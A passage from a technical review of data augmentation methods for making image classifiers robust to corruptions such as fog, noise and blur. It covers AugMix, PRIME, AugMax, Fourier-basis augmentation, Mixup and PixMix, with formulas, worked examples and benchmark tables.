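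In these results, accuracy on fog falls by only two points, compared with almost ten in Yin and colleagues' results, and accuracy on contrast does not fall. The most likely reason is the clean half of each batch. It keeps fine patterns useful during training, much as the clean area does in Patch Gaussian, and clean images prevented the collapse in the 2016 blur experiments. But Rusak and colleagues also used a pretrained network, a fixed noise strength and the compressed test files, and they did not test the clean half separately. Training on stylised photographs (repainted in the style of other pictures) as well as noise turned the loss on fog into a gain. Combining stylised photographs with the 3 by 3 variant raised accuracy on fog to 55%, though clean accuracy fell to 74.1%.

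Their comparison table also lists Patch Gaussian at 54% on fog, a gain of about two points over the Patch Gaussian paper's own baseline, which is about 52% when converted to accuracy. The table's 46% for the standard network comes from a different training run, so the eight-point gap between the two entries overstates the gain.

### Training on Fourier patterns

The wave patterns that make up a heat map can also serve as training noise. In *Fourier-Based Augmentations for Improved Robustness and Uncertainty Calibration*, Soklaski, Yee and Tsiligkaridis (2022) added them to the operations that AugMix blends. They trained a Wide ResNet with four random seeds and drew the frequencies evenly, so that fine patterns, which are more numerous, did not dominate. Adding the wave patterns to AugMix lowered its average error from 10.9% to 9.9% on CIFAR-10-C and from 36.3% to 34.8% on CIFAR-100-C. The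 RMS calibration error fell from 7.6% to 6.7% on CIFAR-10-C and from 13.8% to 12.1% on CIFAR-100-C.

Having more operations does not by itself explain the improvement. Adding brightness, colour, contrast and sharpness operations instead left the CIFAR-10-C error at 10.9%, even though these overlap with the test corruptions. At severity 5 on CIFAR-100-C, training with the wave patterns improved results on several noise and digital corruptions by more than ten points over the standard network, but did worse than plain AugMix on contrast and impulse noise. Soklaski and colleagues overlook these two corruptions when they conclude that there is no loss in robustness.

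The benefit was largest on the wave patterns themselves. With the single most harmful wave pattern of strength 2 added to every CIFAR-10 test image, the AugMix network misclassified 83% of the images, and the network trained on wave patterns misclassified only 15%. A single wave leaves the rest of the image's coarse structure intact, while fog noise disturbs all of it, which may explain why training on waves succeeded and training on fog noise failed.

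In 2024, Vaish, Wang and Strisciuglio, in *Fourier-basis functions to bridge augmentation gap*, extended the idea to ImageNet. Their method, auxiliary Fourier-basis augmentation (AFA), adds one random wave $A$ to each colour channel $c$ of an image:

$$x^a_c=\mathrm{clip}_{[0,1]}\big(x_c+\sigma_c\,A_{f_c,\omega_c}\big).$$

The method draws the frequency $f_c$ and the direction $\omega_c$ uniformly and the strength $\sigma_c$ from an exponential distribution, so most waves are weak and a few are very strong. The network trains on the copy with these waves and on a second copy with standard or other augmentation, which doubles the computation. The loss is the average over the two copies.

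The wavy pictures look so unnatural that they disrupt batch normalisation, the layers in a ResNet that rescale signals by their average and spread. AFA therefore keeps separate statistics for the wavy and ordinary copies, and uses only those from the ordinary copies at test time. When Vaish and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on the wavy copies alone, without the separate statistics or the second loss, accuracy on ImageNet-C rose only from 32.9% to 33.3%, and clean accuracy fell by 2.2 points.

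| Standard augmentation, without and with AFA | Clean accuracy (%) | ImageNet-C accuracy (%) | mCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 68.9 → 68.2 | 32.9 → 35.9 | 84.7 → 81.0 |
| ResNet-50 | 75.6 → 76.5 | 39.2 → 46.2 | 76.7 → 68.0 |
| CCT | 76.4 → 76.9 | 43.9 → 51.9 | 70.7 → 61.0 |

The standard ResNet-50 has 39.2% accuracy on ImageNet-C in both the AFA and ANT papers, which makes comparing their results fairer than usual. AFA reaches 46.2%, below the 50.4% of ANT's 3 by 3 variant. AFA also raised the accuracy of a ResNet-50 trained with AugMix from 43.4% to 50.6%, but that gain may be inflated because the AugMix baseline is weak. Rusak and colleagues measured 48.3% for the ResNet-50 that the AugMix researchers had released.

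CCT, a compact vision transformer, gained slightly more than ResNet-50. Transformers relate distant parts of an image to one another directly, while a ResNet combines neighbouring pixels step by step. On CIFAR-10-C, AFA raised the accuracy of ViT-Lite, another small transformer, from 76.0% to 86.7%. Training on waves therefore helps transformers too, at least on average. But average accuracy can rise while accuracy on fog and contrast falls, as Yin and colleagues found. Their per-corruption results, like those for Patch Gaussian and ANT, come from convolutional networks, so we can't tell from these averages whether transformers trained on noise also lose accuracy on fog and contrast.

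## Random image transformations and the AugMix method

Ordinary transformations such as rotation can make a network more robust without the drop in accuracy on fog and contrast that training on noise often causes. In the Fourier experiments of 2019, AutoAugment improved accuracy on nearly every CIFAR-10-C corruption, although its designers had aimed only for accuracy on clean images.

AutoAugment and its successors share a set of simple operations. Some change the geometry by rotating the picture, slanting it (shearing) or shifting it (translation). Others change the tones. Posterizing reduces the number of brightness levels, and solarizing inverts every pixel brighter than a threshold. Equalizing spreads the brightness values evenly over the available range, and autocontrast stretches them until the darkest pixel is black and the brightest is white. Most operations have an adjustable strength,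 such as the angle of rotation. A policy is a rule for choosing the operations and strengths for each training image.

### Searching for a policy or sampling one

Cubuk, Zoph and colleagues (2018), in *AutoAugment*, used a computer search to find an augmentation policy. A policy consists of many sub-policies, and the software picks one at random for each image. Each sub-policy has two operations, each with a strength and a probability of being used. For example, a hypothetical sub-policy that rotates with probability 0.7 and then solarizes with probability 0.4 would apply both operations to 28% of its images, rotation alone to 42%, solarizing alone to 12% and neither to 18%.

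During the search, a controller network proposes policies and receives a reward based on the validation accuracy of a classifier trained with each one. According to *Population Based Augmentation* (2019), the search trains thousands of classifiers, then combines the five best policies into a final one with 25 sub-policies. *TrivialAugment* (Müller and Hutter, 2021) reports that the search for CIFAR-10 takes more than half a year of computing on one graphics processor, even though it uses a small network and only part of the data.

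*RandAugment* (2019) reduced the search to two numbers, how many operations to apply to each image and the single strength used for all of them. It draws the operations at random. This search is small enough to run on the actual task instead of a smaller substitute. TrivialAugment needs no search. For each image, it picks one operation and one of 31 strengths, both at random.

| Clean accuracy (%) | Search cost, in training runs | CIFAR-100, Wide ResNet-28-10 | ImageNet, ResNet-50 |
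|---|---|---|---|
| Standard augmentation | none | 82.2 | 77.2 |
| AutoAugment | 40 to 800 | 82.9 | 77.6 |
| RandAugment | 4 to 80 | 83.3 | 77.6 |
| TrivialAugment | none | 84.3 | 78.1 |

In Müller and Hutter's comparison, the method with no search does best, so the compute-heavy searches seem to have gained little over random choice. But the comparison only measures accuracy on clean images, and a policy that works well on those may not be the best one for corrupted images.

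### Keeping the test corruptions out of training

AugMix borrows AutoAugment's operations but uses them to improve robustness. Hendrycks and colleagues left out operations that overlap with the test corruptions, such as brightness and contrast, so that the benchmark would still measure robustness to unfamiliar changes. They also left out Cutout and added no noise or blur. They removed the same operations from AutoAugment before comparing the two methods, so the AutoAugment results they report are for a reduced version.

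The separation is not perfect, because equalizing and autocontrast remain in the set and both alter contrast, though they usually raise it while the test corruption lowers it. The removed operations seem to matter little on CIFAR-10-C, since Soklaski and colleagues put four of them back without changing AugMix's error.

### How AugMix alters an image

Applying many operations in a row gives varied pictures, but it can soon make them unrecognisable. AugMix keeps the variety by averaging several moderately altered copies:

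1. Choose one to three operations at random, each with a random strength, and apply them in sequence to the original image. Do this three times, starting from the original each time, to get three altered copies. Each sequence is called a chain.
2. Draw three random weights $w_1,w_2,w_3$ that add up to 1, and average the three copies with these weights.
3. Draw another random weight $m$ between 0 and 1, and blend the average with the original image.

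In symbols, where $x$ is the original image,

$$x_{\text{aug}}=\sum_{i=1}^{3}w_i\,\text{chain}_i(x),\qquad x_{\text{augmix}}=m\,x+(1-m)\,x_{\text{aug}}.$$

AugMix draws the three weights from a Dirichlet distribution and $m$ from a Beta distribution. The parameters of both default to 1, so every combination of weights is equally likely, and so is every value of $m$. Some training images therefore come out almost unchanged and others heavily altered.

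The arithmetic is easy to follow for a single pixel. Suppose that a pixel has brightness 0.60 on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), and that the random draws are as follows:

| Invented chain | Brightness at this position | Weight | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posterize | 0.50 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Solarize, then rotate | 0.30 | 0.3 | 0.09 |
| Translate, shear, then equalize | 0.90 | 0.2 | 0.18 |

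Posterizing rounds 0.60 down to 0.50. In the second chain, solarizing turns 0.60 into 0.40, but the rotation then moves a different pixel, with brightness 0.30, into this position. The third chain also brings in a pixel from elsewhere. The weighted average of the three chains is 0.25 + 0.09 + 0.18 = 0.52. If $m$ is 0.4, the final value is 0.4 × 0.60 + 0.6 × 0.52 = 0.552.

### The consistency loss

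AugMix makes two such blends of each image, with fresh random draws for each. The network predicts class probabilities for the original and both blends. All three pictures show the same object, so a consistency loss penalises disagreement between the predictions.

Write $p_1$ for the prediction on the original and $p_2$ and $p_3$ for those on the two blends. Their average is $M=(p_1+p_2+p_3)/3$. The Jensen-Shannon divergence measures how far the three predictions are from this average:

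$$\mathrm{JS}(p_1;p_2;p_3)=\frac{1}{3}\sum_{j=1}^{3}\mathrm{KL}(p_j\,\|\,M),\qquad \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,M)=\sum_{k}p(k)\ln\frac{p(k)}{M(k)}.$$

The second formula is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another, and $k$ runs over the classes. The full training loss is

$$\mathcal L(p_1,y)+\lambda\,\mathrm{JS}(p_1;p_2;p_3),$$

where $\mathcal L$ is the usual classification loss, $y$ is the correct label and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty. Only the original image enters the classification loss. The blends affect training through the penalty alone.

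For example, suppose the network gives "frog" a probability of 0.8 on the original, 0.6 on one blend and 0.4 on the other, with "toad" as the only alternative. The average prediction is 0.6 for frog and 0.4 for toad. The three KL terms are about 0.092, 0 and 0.081, and their mean, the JS divergence, is about 0.058. The JS divergence is zero when the predictions are identical and never exceeds ln 3, or about 1.10. An ordinary KL divergence between two predictions has no upper limit, so a single strange blend could dominate the training step.

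Hendrycks and colleagues found that comparing the original image with one blend worked less well than comparing it with two, and that adding a third brought only a marginal gain.

### What each part contributes

To separate the effects of AugMix's parts, Hendrycks and colleagues trained a Wide ResNet-40-2 with different combinations of them. "One random chain" means each image goes through a single sequence of random operations, without blending.

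| Wide ResNet-40-2, error (%) | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-100-C |
|---|---|---|
| Standard augmentation | 26.9 | 53.3 |
| AutoAugment, reduced | 23.9 | 49.6 |
| One random chain | 17.0 | 43.6 |
| One random chain and consistency loss | 14.7 | 40.8 |
| Blending without consistency loss | 13.1 | 39.8 |
| AugMix, all parts | 11.2 | 35.9 |

On CIFAR-10-C, the random operations alone account for 9.9 points of the 15.7-point reduction in error. Blending removes another 3.9 points without the consistency loss and 3.5 with it. The consistency loss removes 2.3 points without blending and 1.9 with it. Each helps almost as much when the other is already in place, so their benefits overlap little.

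On CIFAR-100-C, the random operations again contribute the most, 9.7 of the 17.4 points. There, blending and the consistency loss together contribute slightly more than the sum of their separate effects. These differences are unlikely to be due to chance. *AugMax* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2021) reports an average CIFAR-10-C error of 11.0% across three AugMix training runs of the same network, with a standard deviation of only 0.03 points.

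The random chain also beats AutoAugment's searched policy, with 17.0% error against 23.9%. The search optimizes for accuracy on clean images, and the policy it finds is less varied than random sampling. A network trained with a narrow policy may learn only those particular alterations, as the networks trained on one type of blur or noise did.

The gains hold for other networks too. AugMix lowered the average error of four network designs from 29.0% to 12.5% on CIFAR-10-C and from 55.6% to 38.3% on CIFAR-100-C. Error on clean CIFAR-10 images changed little, from 5.4% to 5.1%. AugMix reduced the error for every CIFAR-10-C corruption at every severity. A Fourier heat map shows why it avoids the weakness of Gaussian augmentation. The AugMix network was far more robust than the standard one to perturbations at medium and high frequencies, and it stayed robust at the low frequencies that fog and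 contrast corruptions affect.

### Results on ImageNet-C

On ImageNet, AugMix lowered the mCE of a ResNet-50 from 80.6 to 68.4 and its clean error from 23.9% to 22.4%. The table gives corruption errors relative to AlexNet's. "Random policy" applies the same operations as AugMix at random strengths, without blending or the consistency loss.

| ResNet-50 | Standard | AutoAugment, reduced | Random policy | AugMix |
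|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean error (%) | 23.9 | 22.8 | 23.6 | 22.4 |
| mCE | 80.6 | 72.7 | 76.1 | 68.4 |
| Gaussian noise | 79 | 69 | 70 | 65 |
| Shot noise | 80 | 68 | 71 | 66 |
| Impulse noise | 82 | 72 | 72 | 67 |
| Defocus blur | 82 | 77 | 80 | 70 |
| Glass blur | 90 | 83 | 86 | 80 |
| Motion blur | 84 | 80 | 82 | 66 |
| Zoom blur | 80 | 81 | 81 | 66 |
| Snow | 86 | 79 | 81 | 75 |
| Frost | 81 | 75 | 77 | 72 |
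| Fog | 75 | 64 | 72 | 67 |
| Brightness | 65 | 56 | 61 | 58 |
| Contrast | 79 | 70 | 75 | 58 |
| Elastic | 91 | 88 | 88 | 79 |
| Pixelation | 77 | 57 | 73 | 69 |
| JPEG | 80 | 71 | 72 | 69 |

AugMix lowers the error on all 15 corruptions, but unevenly. The corruption error falls by 21 points on contrast (79 to 58), 11 on snow (86 to 75) and 7 on brightness (65 to 58). Multiplying the corruption errors by AlexNet's error rates gives the share of images misclassified, which falls from about 67% to 49% on contrast, 75% to 65% on snow and 37% to 33% on brightness. Some of the improvement on brightness reflects better clean accuracy.

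The CIFAR ablation is a poor guide to which parts of AugMix matter on larger photographs. On ImageNet, the random policy lowers the mCE by only 4.5 of the 12.2 points, so blending and the consistency loss together account for most of the gain. AutoAugment's searched policy also beats the random one, the reverse of the CIFAR result, and AutoAugment does better than AugMix on fog, brightness and especially pixelation.

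AugMix outdoes the random policy most on contrast (by 17 points), motion blur (16) and zoom blur (15). On zoom blur, random operations without blending do not help at all. Blending probably helps because it produces images that resemble these corruptions, even though none of AugMix's operations is a blur. Modas, Rade and colleagues (2021) found in *PRIME* that averaging geometrically distorted copies of a photograph produces smears that look like zoom blur. Blending with a solarized copy should also lower contrast, because it averages bright pixels with their dark inverses.

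Longer training may account for part of the gain. Hendrycks and colleagues report training for 180 passes through the data with AutoAugment and AugMix, which suggests that the baseline had a shorter schedule. They also found that the mCE changed little when they varied the number and length of AugMix's chains. AugMix also improved calibration and made predictions steadier. Adding stylised photographs lowered the mCE further, to 64.9.

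### AugMax: choosing the worst blend

AugMix draws its blending weights at random, so many blends are easy for the network. AugMax still picks the operations at random but searches for the weights that hurt the classifier most:

$$m^*,w^*=\arg\max_{m,\,w}\;\mathcal L\big(f(g(x;m,w)),\,y\big),$$

where $g$ is the blending procedure and $f$ the classifier. Wang and colleagues take ten small steps towards higher loss for each CIFAR image and five for each ImageNet image, then train on the result.

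Batch normalisation works less well with these harder images, as it did with AFA's wavy images. Wang and colleagues therefore keep separate statistics for clean and altered images, and normalise half of each layer's channels image by image. This change accounts for much of the improvement. For a Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10-C, the new normalisation alone raised AugMix's accuracy from 89.0% to 89.7%, and adding the worst-case weights raised it to 90.7%.

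Training with the most harmful operation strengths reduced accuracy on corrupted images. A ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100 with AugMix classified 62.7% of corrupted images correctly, compared with 48.5% for standard augmentation. AugMax, which searches only for the worst mixing weights, reached 64.0%, but searching for the worst operation strengths as well lowered accuracy to 38.7%. An extreme rotation or shift can destroy much of the picture, whereas a blend always stays between the original and its altered copies.

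AugMax gains much less on large photographs. It raised a ResNet-18's accuracy on ImageNet-C from 34.6% to only 35.0%, lowered clean accuracy by 0.4 points and took about 45% more time per epoch than AugMix.

### PRIME: a wider range of transformations

PRIME keeps AugMix's structure of blended chains but replaces the fixed list of operations with three families of random transformations. The first applies a random filter, which can blur or sharpen the image. The second warps the image by shifting each point by a small, smoothly varying amount. The third changes the colours. For each family, Modas and colleagues set a strength and a degree of smoothness, then use the principle of maximum entropy to choose the most random distribution that meets these limits, which avoids favouring any particular distortion.

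The table compares AugMix with both successors. Each row comes from one paper and one network.

| Accuracy (%), AugMix → successor | Clean images | Corrupted images |
|---|---|---|
| AugMax, ResNeXt-29, CIFAR-10 | 96.3 → 96.4 | 89.1 → 92.1 |
| AugMax, ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 95.8 → 95.8 | 89.5 → 90.4 |
| PRIME, ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 95.2 → 94.2 | 88.6 → 89.8 |
| AugMax, ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 78.2 → 78.7 | 62.7 → 65.8 |
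| PRIME, ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 78.2 → 78.4 | 64.9 → 68.2 |
| AugMax, ResNet-18, ImageNet | 68.1 → 67.6 | 34.6 → 35.0 |
| PRIME, ResNet-50, ImageNet | 77.5 → 77.0 | 48.3 → 55.0 |

On CIFAR-10-C, neither method beats AugMix by more than about three points. On ImageNet-C, PRIME beats AugMix by almost seven points, with an mCE of 57.5 against 65.3, even without the consistency loss, which Modas and colleagues left out on ImageNet to save computation.

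Much of PRIME's strength against noise comes from its colour transformation:

$$\gamma(x)=x+\sum_{n}\beta_n\sin(\pi n x),$$

where $x$ is a pixel's brightness in one colour channel and the $\beta_n$ are random numbers. The frequency $n$ can be as high as about 500. At such frequencies, two brightness levels that look the same to a person can fall on opposite sides of the wave, so one gets lighter and the other darker. A smooth patch of sky then comes out grainy. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, this transformation alone raised a ResNet-18's accuracy on the noise corruptions from 27.3% to 67.4%. PRIME thus obeys the rule against adding noise in training while producing pictures that look noisy.

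Modas and colleagues also measured how closely the training images resemble the test corruptions. They took 1,000 ImageNet photographs, altered each 100 times, and found the altered copy nearest to each corrupted version, measuring distance in the internal representation of a separately trained network. The average distance was 0.025 for the clean photographs, 0.017 for AugMix and 0.008 for PRIME. Without blending, it rose to 0.021 for AugMix and 0.011 for PRIME. Blending therefore brings the training images closer to the test corruptions, but the choice of transformations has a larger effect. This helps explain PRIME's high score, but its advantage may be smaller on corruptions that look different from these.

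When Modas and colleagues scaled up the strengths of all the transformations from near zero, accuracy on corrupted images rose while clean accuracy fell. Beyond a certain strength, both declined. The best strength on CIFAR-10 was about a fifth of the default.

### TrivialAugment with soft labels

TrivialAugment's designers tested it on clean images, but it also improves robustness. Siedel, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Combined Image Data Augmentations diminish the benefits of Adaptive Label Smoothing*, trained a Wide ResNet-28-4 five times with each method. Compared with random flips alone, TrivialAugment raised clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 93.9% to 96.4% and accuracy under corruption from 73.0% to 86.8%. Adding Patch Gaussian raised accuracy under corruption to 91.0% with almost no loss of clean accuracy.

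These scores are not directly comparable with AugMix's. Siedel and colleagues average over 19 corruptions, and TrivialAugment's operations include the brightness and contrast changes that AugMix leaves out. Patch Gaussian also trains on one of the test corruptions.

Their main question was whether a heavily altered image should keep a fully confident label. A soft label spreads some of the probability over the other classes, and adaptive label smoothing spreads more of it as the alteration gets stronger. In one version, the probability of the correct class is

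$$1-\phi^2(1-p_{\min}),$$

where $\phi$ is the strength of the alteration, from 0 to 1, and $p_{\min}$ is the lowest probability allowed. With $p_{\min}=0.7$, a frog rotated at half strength is labelled 92.5% frog, and one rotated at full strength 70%. If $p_{\min}$ is set to chance, which is 10% on CIFAR-10, the labels are 77.5% and 10%, so the label of the most strongly rotated frog carries no information.

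Soft labels improved clean accuracy when training used only one kind of transformation, but the benefit disappeared as the researchers added more kinds. With all of TrivialAugment's operations, the mild version left accuracy on corrupted CIFAR-10 images essentially unchanged (87.1% with ordinary labels, 86.9% with soft ones), and the stronger version, which goes down to chance, lowered it to 85.4%. On TinyImageNet, a 200-class set of small photographs, the stronger version lowered accuracy on corrupted images from 31.0% to 26.4%. Siedel and colleagues suspect that very uncertain labels keep the network from learning that a strongly altered frog is still a frog. AugMix's consistency loss instead pushes the network towards the same prediction for the altered and original pictures.

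### AugMix among current methods

Researchers still use AugMix as a baseline. *Suppress and Diversify* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) compares it with other methods on ResNet-50. The first three networks in the table trained for 90 epochs on the same schedule. The modern recipe uses TrivialAugment, mixing of different images, random erasing, label smoothing and 600 epochs of training.

| ResNet-50 | Clean accuracy (%) | mCE |
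|---|---|---|
| Standard augmentation | 75.7 | 76.7 |
| AugMix | 76.2 | 72.8 |
| TrivialAugment | 76.7 | 70.3 |
| Modern recipe | 80.7 | 66.5 |

AugMix lowers the mCE by only 3.9 points here, versus 12.2 in its own paper. Yang and colleagues used a ready-made PyTorch module for the blending and mention no consistency loss, and they trained for half as long. Both differences probably weaken AugMix, so the table is better evidence about blending on a short schedule than about the full method. Their own technique adjusts the network's first layer early in training. It keeps the filters whose output changes least under corruption and replaces the others with flipped or rearranged copies of the ones it keeps. Adding this technique to AugMix lowered the mCE from 72.8 to 68.1 but reduced clean accuracy by 1.3 points.

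AugMix is still competitive on CIFAR-10-C, where newer methods of the same type lead by only one to three points, but it has fallen behind on ImageNet-C. There, PRIME clearly beats it on the same network, and the modern recipe almost matches the released AugMix network's mCE of 65.3 and has about three points higher clean accuracy. Using a newer and larger network makes a bigger difference. ConvNeXt-Base, a convolutional design from 2022, reached an mCE of 53.6 with a modern recipe and no AugMix.

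## Mixing images, textures, styles and generated pictures

AugMix and PRIME make every training picture from the original image alone. Other methods add outside material, such as a second photograph, a fractal, the style of a painting or a picture from a generative model. The added material exposes the network to patterns that no rotation or colour change would produce. It can also make the label ambiguous, since a picture that is half frog and half truck has no single correct class.

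### Cutout, CutMix and Mixup

Cutout blanks out a random square, often half as wide as the image, and leaves the label unchanged. CutMix fills the square with a patch of another training image and mixes the two images' labels in proportion to their areas. A 16 by 16 patch covers a quarter of a CIFAR image, so a frog image with a truck patch is labeled 75% frog and 25% truck.

Mixup averages two whole training images, pixel by pixel, and averages their labels in the same proportion:

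$$\tilde x=\lambda x_i+(1-\lambda)x_j,\qquad \tilde y=\lambda y_i+(1-\lambda)y_j.$$

Here $x_i$ and $x_j$ are the images, $y_i$ and $y_j$ are their labels, and $\lambda$ is a random number between 0 and 1 drawn from a Beta distribution. With $\lambda=0.7$, mixing a frog pixel of brightness 0.60 with a truck pixel of brightness 0.20 gives a pixel of brightness 0.7 × 0.60 + 0.3 × 0.20 = 0.48, and the label is 70% frog and 30% truck.

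In the AugMix paper, Hendrycks and colleagues tested all three methods on four networks. The table gives the mean errors.

| Mean error of four networks (%) | Clean CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-100-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard augmentation | 5.4 | 29.0 | 55.6 |
| Cutout | 4.9 | 30.2 | 56.1 |
| CutMix | 5.0 | 30.3 | 55.5 |
| Mixup | 5.2 | 23.5 | 52.6 |

Cutout and CutMix lower the clean error most, yet both raise the error on CIFAR-10-C. This is probably because both methods leave the pixels outside the square unchanged, so the network can still rely on fine detail. The Fourier heat map of a Cutout network supports this explanation, as the network is about as sensitive to medium and high frequencies as a standard one. Mixup changes every pixel and lowers the error on CIFAR-10-C by 5.5 points. It also makes networks less confident.

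Mixup does not combine well with AugMix. Applying AugMix on top of Mixup gave a Wide ResNet an error of 13.3% on CIFAR-10-C, compared with 11.2% for AugMix alone. Hendrycks and colleagues suspect the cause is manifold intrusion, which occurs when a blend of two classes looks like a third. For example, a handwritten 1 laid over a 5 can look like an 8, but its label is part 1 and part 5.

### PixMix: fractals and feature visualizations

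Mixing in pictures that belong to no class avoids this conflict, because the training image can keep its original label. For *PIXMIX*, Hendrycks, Zou and colleagues (2021) downloaded 14,230 colourful fractals, which repeat similar shapes at many scales, from curated collections on the art site DeviantArt. They also collected 4,700 feature visualizations, synthetic images that strongly activate particular neurons in a trained network. They reason that these pictures add structure to a training image because they are full of edges, curves and junctions, whereas random noise adds only disorder.

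PixMix alters an image as follows:

1. With probability one half, apply a random operation, such as rotation or posterizing, to the original. Otherwise leave it unchanged.
2. Choose a number of mixing rounds at random, from zero to four.
3. In each round, pick either a freshly altered copy of the original or a random picture from the mixing set, with equal probability.
4. Combine this picture with the current image, by addition or by multiplication.
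5. Train on the result with the original label.

If $x$ is a pixel of the current image and $p$ is the matching pixel of the other picture, addition gives $ax+bp$ and multiplication gives $x^a p^b$. The method draws $a$ and $b$ independently from Beta distributions, so they don't have to add to 1. With $x=0.60$, $p=0.20$, $a=0.7$ and $b=0.5$, addition gives 0.52 and multiplication gives 0.31. Under these rules, about one image in ten gets only the standard flips and crops, and about six in ten contain at least one fractal or feature visualization.

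Hendrycks and colleagues measured PixMix unusually thoroughly, scoring the same networks on many properties. The next two tables show results for a Wide ResNet-40-4 trained for 100 epochs. The adversarial attack searches for a harmful change in 20 steps and may alter each pixel by up to 2/255. The anomaly score measures how well a network separates test images from unrelated pictures, such as noise, textures and house numbers. A score of 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. Lower is better in all the other rows.

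| CIFAR-10 | Standard | Cutout | Mixup | CutMix | AutoAugment | AugMix | PixMix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean error (%) | 4.4 | 3.6 | 4.2 | 4.0 | 3.9 | 4.3 | 4.2 |
| Error, CIFAR-10-C (%) | 26.4 | 25.9 | 21.0 | 26.5 | 22.2 | 12.4 | 9.5 |
| Error, CIFAR-10-C-bar (%) | 26.4 | 24.5 | 22.1 | 25.4 | 24.4 | 16.4 | 13.6 |
| Flip probability (%) | 3.4 | 3.7 | 2.9 | 3.5 | 3.6 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| Error under attack (%) | 91.3 | 96.0 | 93.3 | 92.1 | 95.1 | 86.8 | 82.1 |
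| RMS calibration error, clean (%) | 6.4 | 3.3 | 12.5 | 5.0 | 4.0 | 5.1 | 2.6 |
| RMS calibration error, CIFAR-10-C (%) | 22.7 | 17.8 | 12.1 | 18.6 | 14.8 | 9.4 | 3.7 |
| RMS calibration error, C-bar (%) | 22.4 | 17.5 | 10.9 | 17.8 | 16.6 | 12.6 | 5.3 |
| Anomaly score | 91.9 | 91.4 | 88.2 | 92.0 | 93.2 | 89.2 | 97.0 |

| CIFAR-100 | Standard | Cutout | Mixup | CutMix | AutoAugment | AugMix | PixMix |
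|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean error (%) | 21.3 | 19.9 | 21.1 | 20.3 | 19.6 | 20.6 | 20.3 |
| Error, CIFAR-100-C (%) | 50.0 | 51.5 | 48.0 | 51.5 | 47.0 | 35.4 | 30.5 |
| Error, CIFAR-100-C-bar (%) | 52.0 | 50.2 | 49.8 | 49.6 | 46.8 | 41.2 | 36.7 |
| Flip probability (%) | 10.7 | 11.9 | 9.5 | 12.0 | 11.2 | 6.5 | 5.7 |
| Error under attack (%) | 96.8 | 98.5 | 97.4 | 97.0 | 98.1 | 95.6 | 92.9 |
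| RMS calibration error, clean (%) | 14.6 | 11.4 | 10.5 | 12.2 | 9.9 | 12.5 | 7.0 |
| RMS calibration error, CIFAR-100-C (%) | 31.2 | 31.1 | 13.0 | 29.3 | 24.9 | 18.8 | 8.1 |
| RMS calibration error, C-bar (%) | 30.9 | 29.4 | 12.9 | 26.5 | 22.8 | 22.5 | 8.9 |
| Anomaly score | 77.7 | 74.3 | 71.7 | 74.4 | 80.4 | 84.9 | 89.3 |

PixMix is the only method that beats standard augmentation in every row of both tables. It leads AugMix partly because Hendrycks and colleagues left out AugMix's consistency loss, which needs about three times the memory. In a 2023 comparison on the same network, AugMix was at 10.0% on CIFAR-10-C, only half a point behind PixMix. PixMix's improvement under attack is also small in practice, since attacks still succeed on 82% of CIFAR-10 images.

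For ImageNet, Hendrycks and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained ResNet-50 for 90 epochs with each method. They added training on stylised photographs and a test on ImageNet-R, which contains paintings, toys, cartoons and other renditions of the same objects. They left out the attack because it reduced every network's accuracy to zero.

| ImageNet | Standard | Cutout | Mixup | CutMix | AutoAugment | AugMix | Stylized | PixMix |
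|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean error (%) | 23.9 | 22.6 | 22.7 | 22.9 | 22.4 | 22.8 | 25.4 | 22.6 |
| mCE | 78.2 | 76.9 | 72.7 | 77.8 | 73.8 | 71.0 | 70.9 | 65.8 |
| Error, ImageNet-C-bar (%) | 61.0 | 60.2 | 55.0 | 59.8 | 58.0 | 56.5 | 57.6 | 44.3 |
| Error, ImageNet-R (%) | 63.8 | 64.8 | 62.3 | 66.5 | 61.9 | 61.7 | 58.5 | 60.1 |
| Mean flip rate | 58.0 | 57.9 | 54.3 | 60.3 | 54.2 | 52.7 | 54.4 | 51.1 |
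| RMS calibration error, clean (%) | 5.6 | 3.8 | 5.8 | 6.2 | 3.6 | 4.5 | 4.2 | 3.6 |
| RMS calibration error, ImageNet-C (%) | 12.0 | 11.1 | 7.3 | 9.1 | 8.0 | 9.2 | 6.5 | 6.3 |
| RMS calibration error, C-bar (%) | 20.7 | 17.1 | 13.2 | 15.3 | 14.3 | 15.0 | 14.0 | 5.8 |
| RMS calibration error, ImageNet-R (%) | 19.7 | 14.6 | 44.6 | 43.5 | 12.6 | 13.2 | 16.2 | 11.0 |
| Anomaly score | 79.7 | 81.7 | 72.2 | 78.4 | 84.4 | 84.2 | 84.8 | 85.7 |

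The 12.4-point fall in mCE is uneven. The next table averages the corruption errors within each of the benchmark's four families.

| Mean corruption error by family | Standard | Mixup | AugMix | Stylized | PixMix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 79.3 | 71.3 | 69.7 | 65.0 | 52.0 |
| Blur | 82.5 | 80.3 | 76.3 | 77.5 | 78.8 |
| Weather | 72.3 | 65.5 | 65.8 | 68.3 | 60.0 |
| Digital | 79.3 | 73.5 | 72.3 | 71.5 | 69.3 |

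PixMix does much better than the others on noise but worse than AugMix on blur, likely because the fractals it mixes into photographs add fine detail, which blur removes. Outside the noise corruptions, PixMix improves most on contrast (75 to 53) and snow (80 to 62). Mixup also improves most on contrast (75 to 64), probably because averaging two unrelated pictures reduces the contrast of both.

### How much the outside pictures contribute

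Most of PixMix's gain in accuracy does not depend on fractals. Hendrycks and colleagues also tested the method on CIFAR-100 without a mixing set, combining each image only with altered copies of itself, and with other collections of pictures as the mixing set.

| Pictures available for mixing | Error, CIFAR-100-C (%) | RMS calibration error (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (standard augmentation) | 50.0 | 31.2 |
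| Altered copies of the image only | 34.1 | 15.5 |
| Copies and 300,000 web photographs | 34.5 | 12.9 |
| Copies and black-and-white fractals | 33.9 | 12.0 |
| Copies and colour fractals | 32.3 | 8.7 |
| Copies and feature visualizations | 30.3 | 9.9 |
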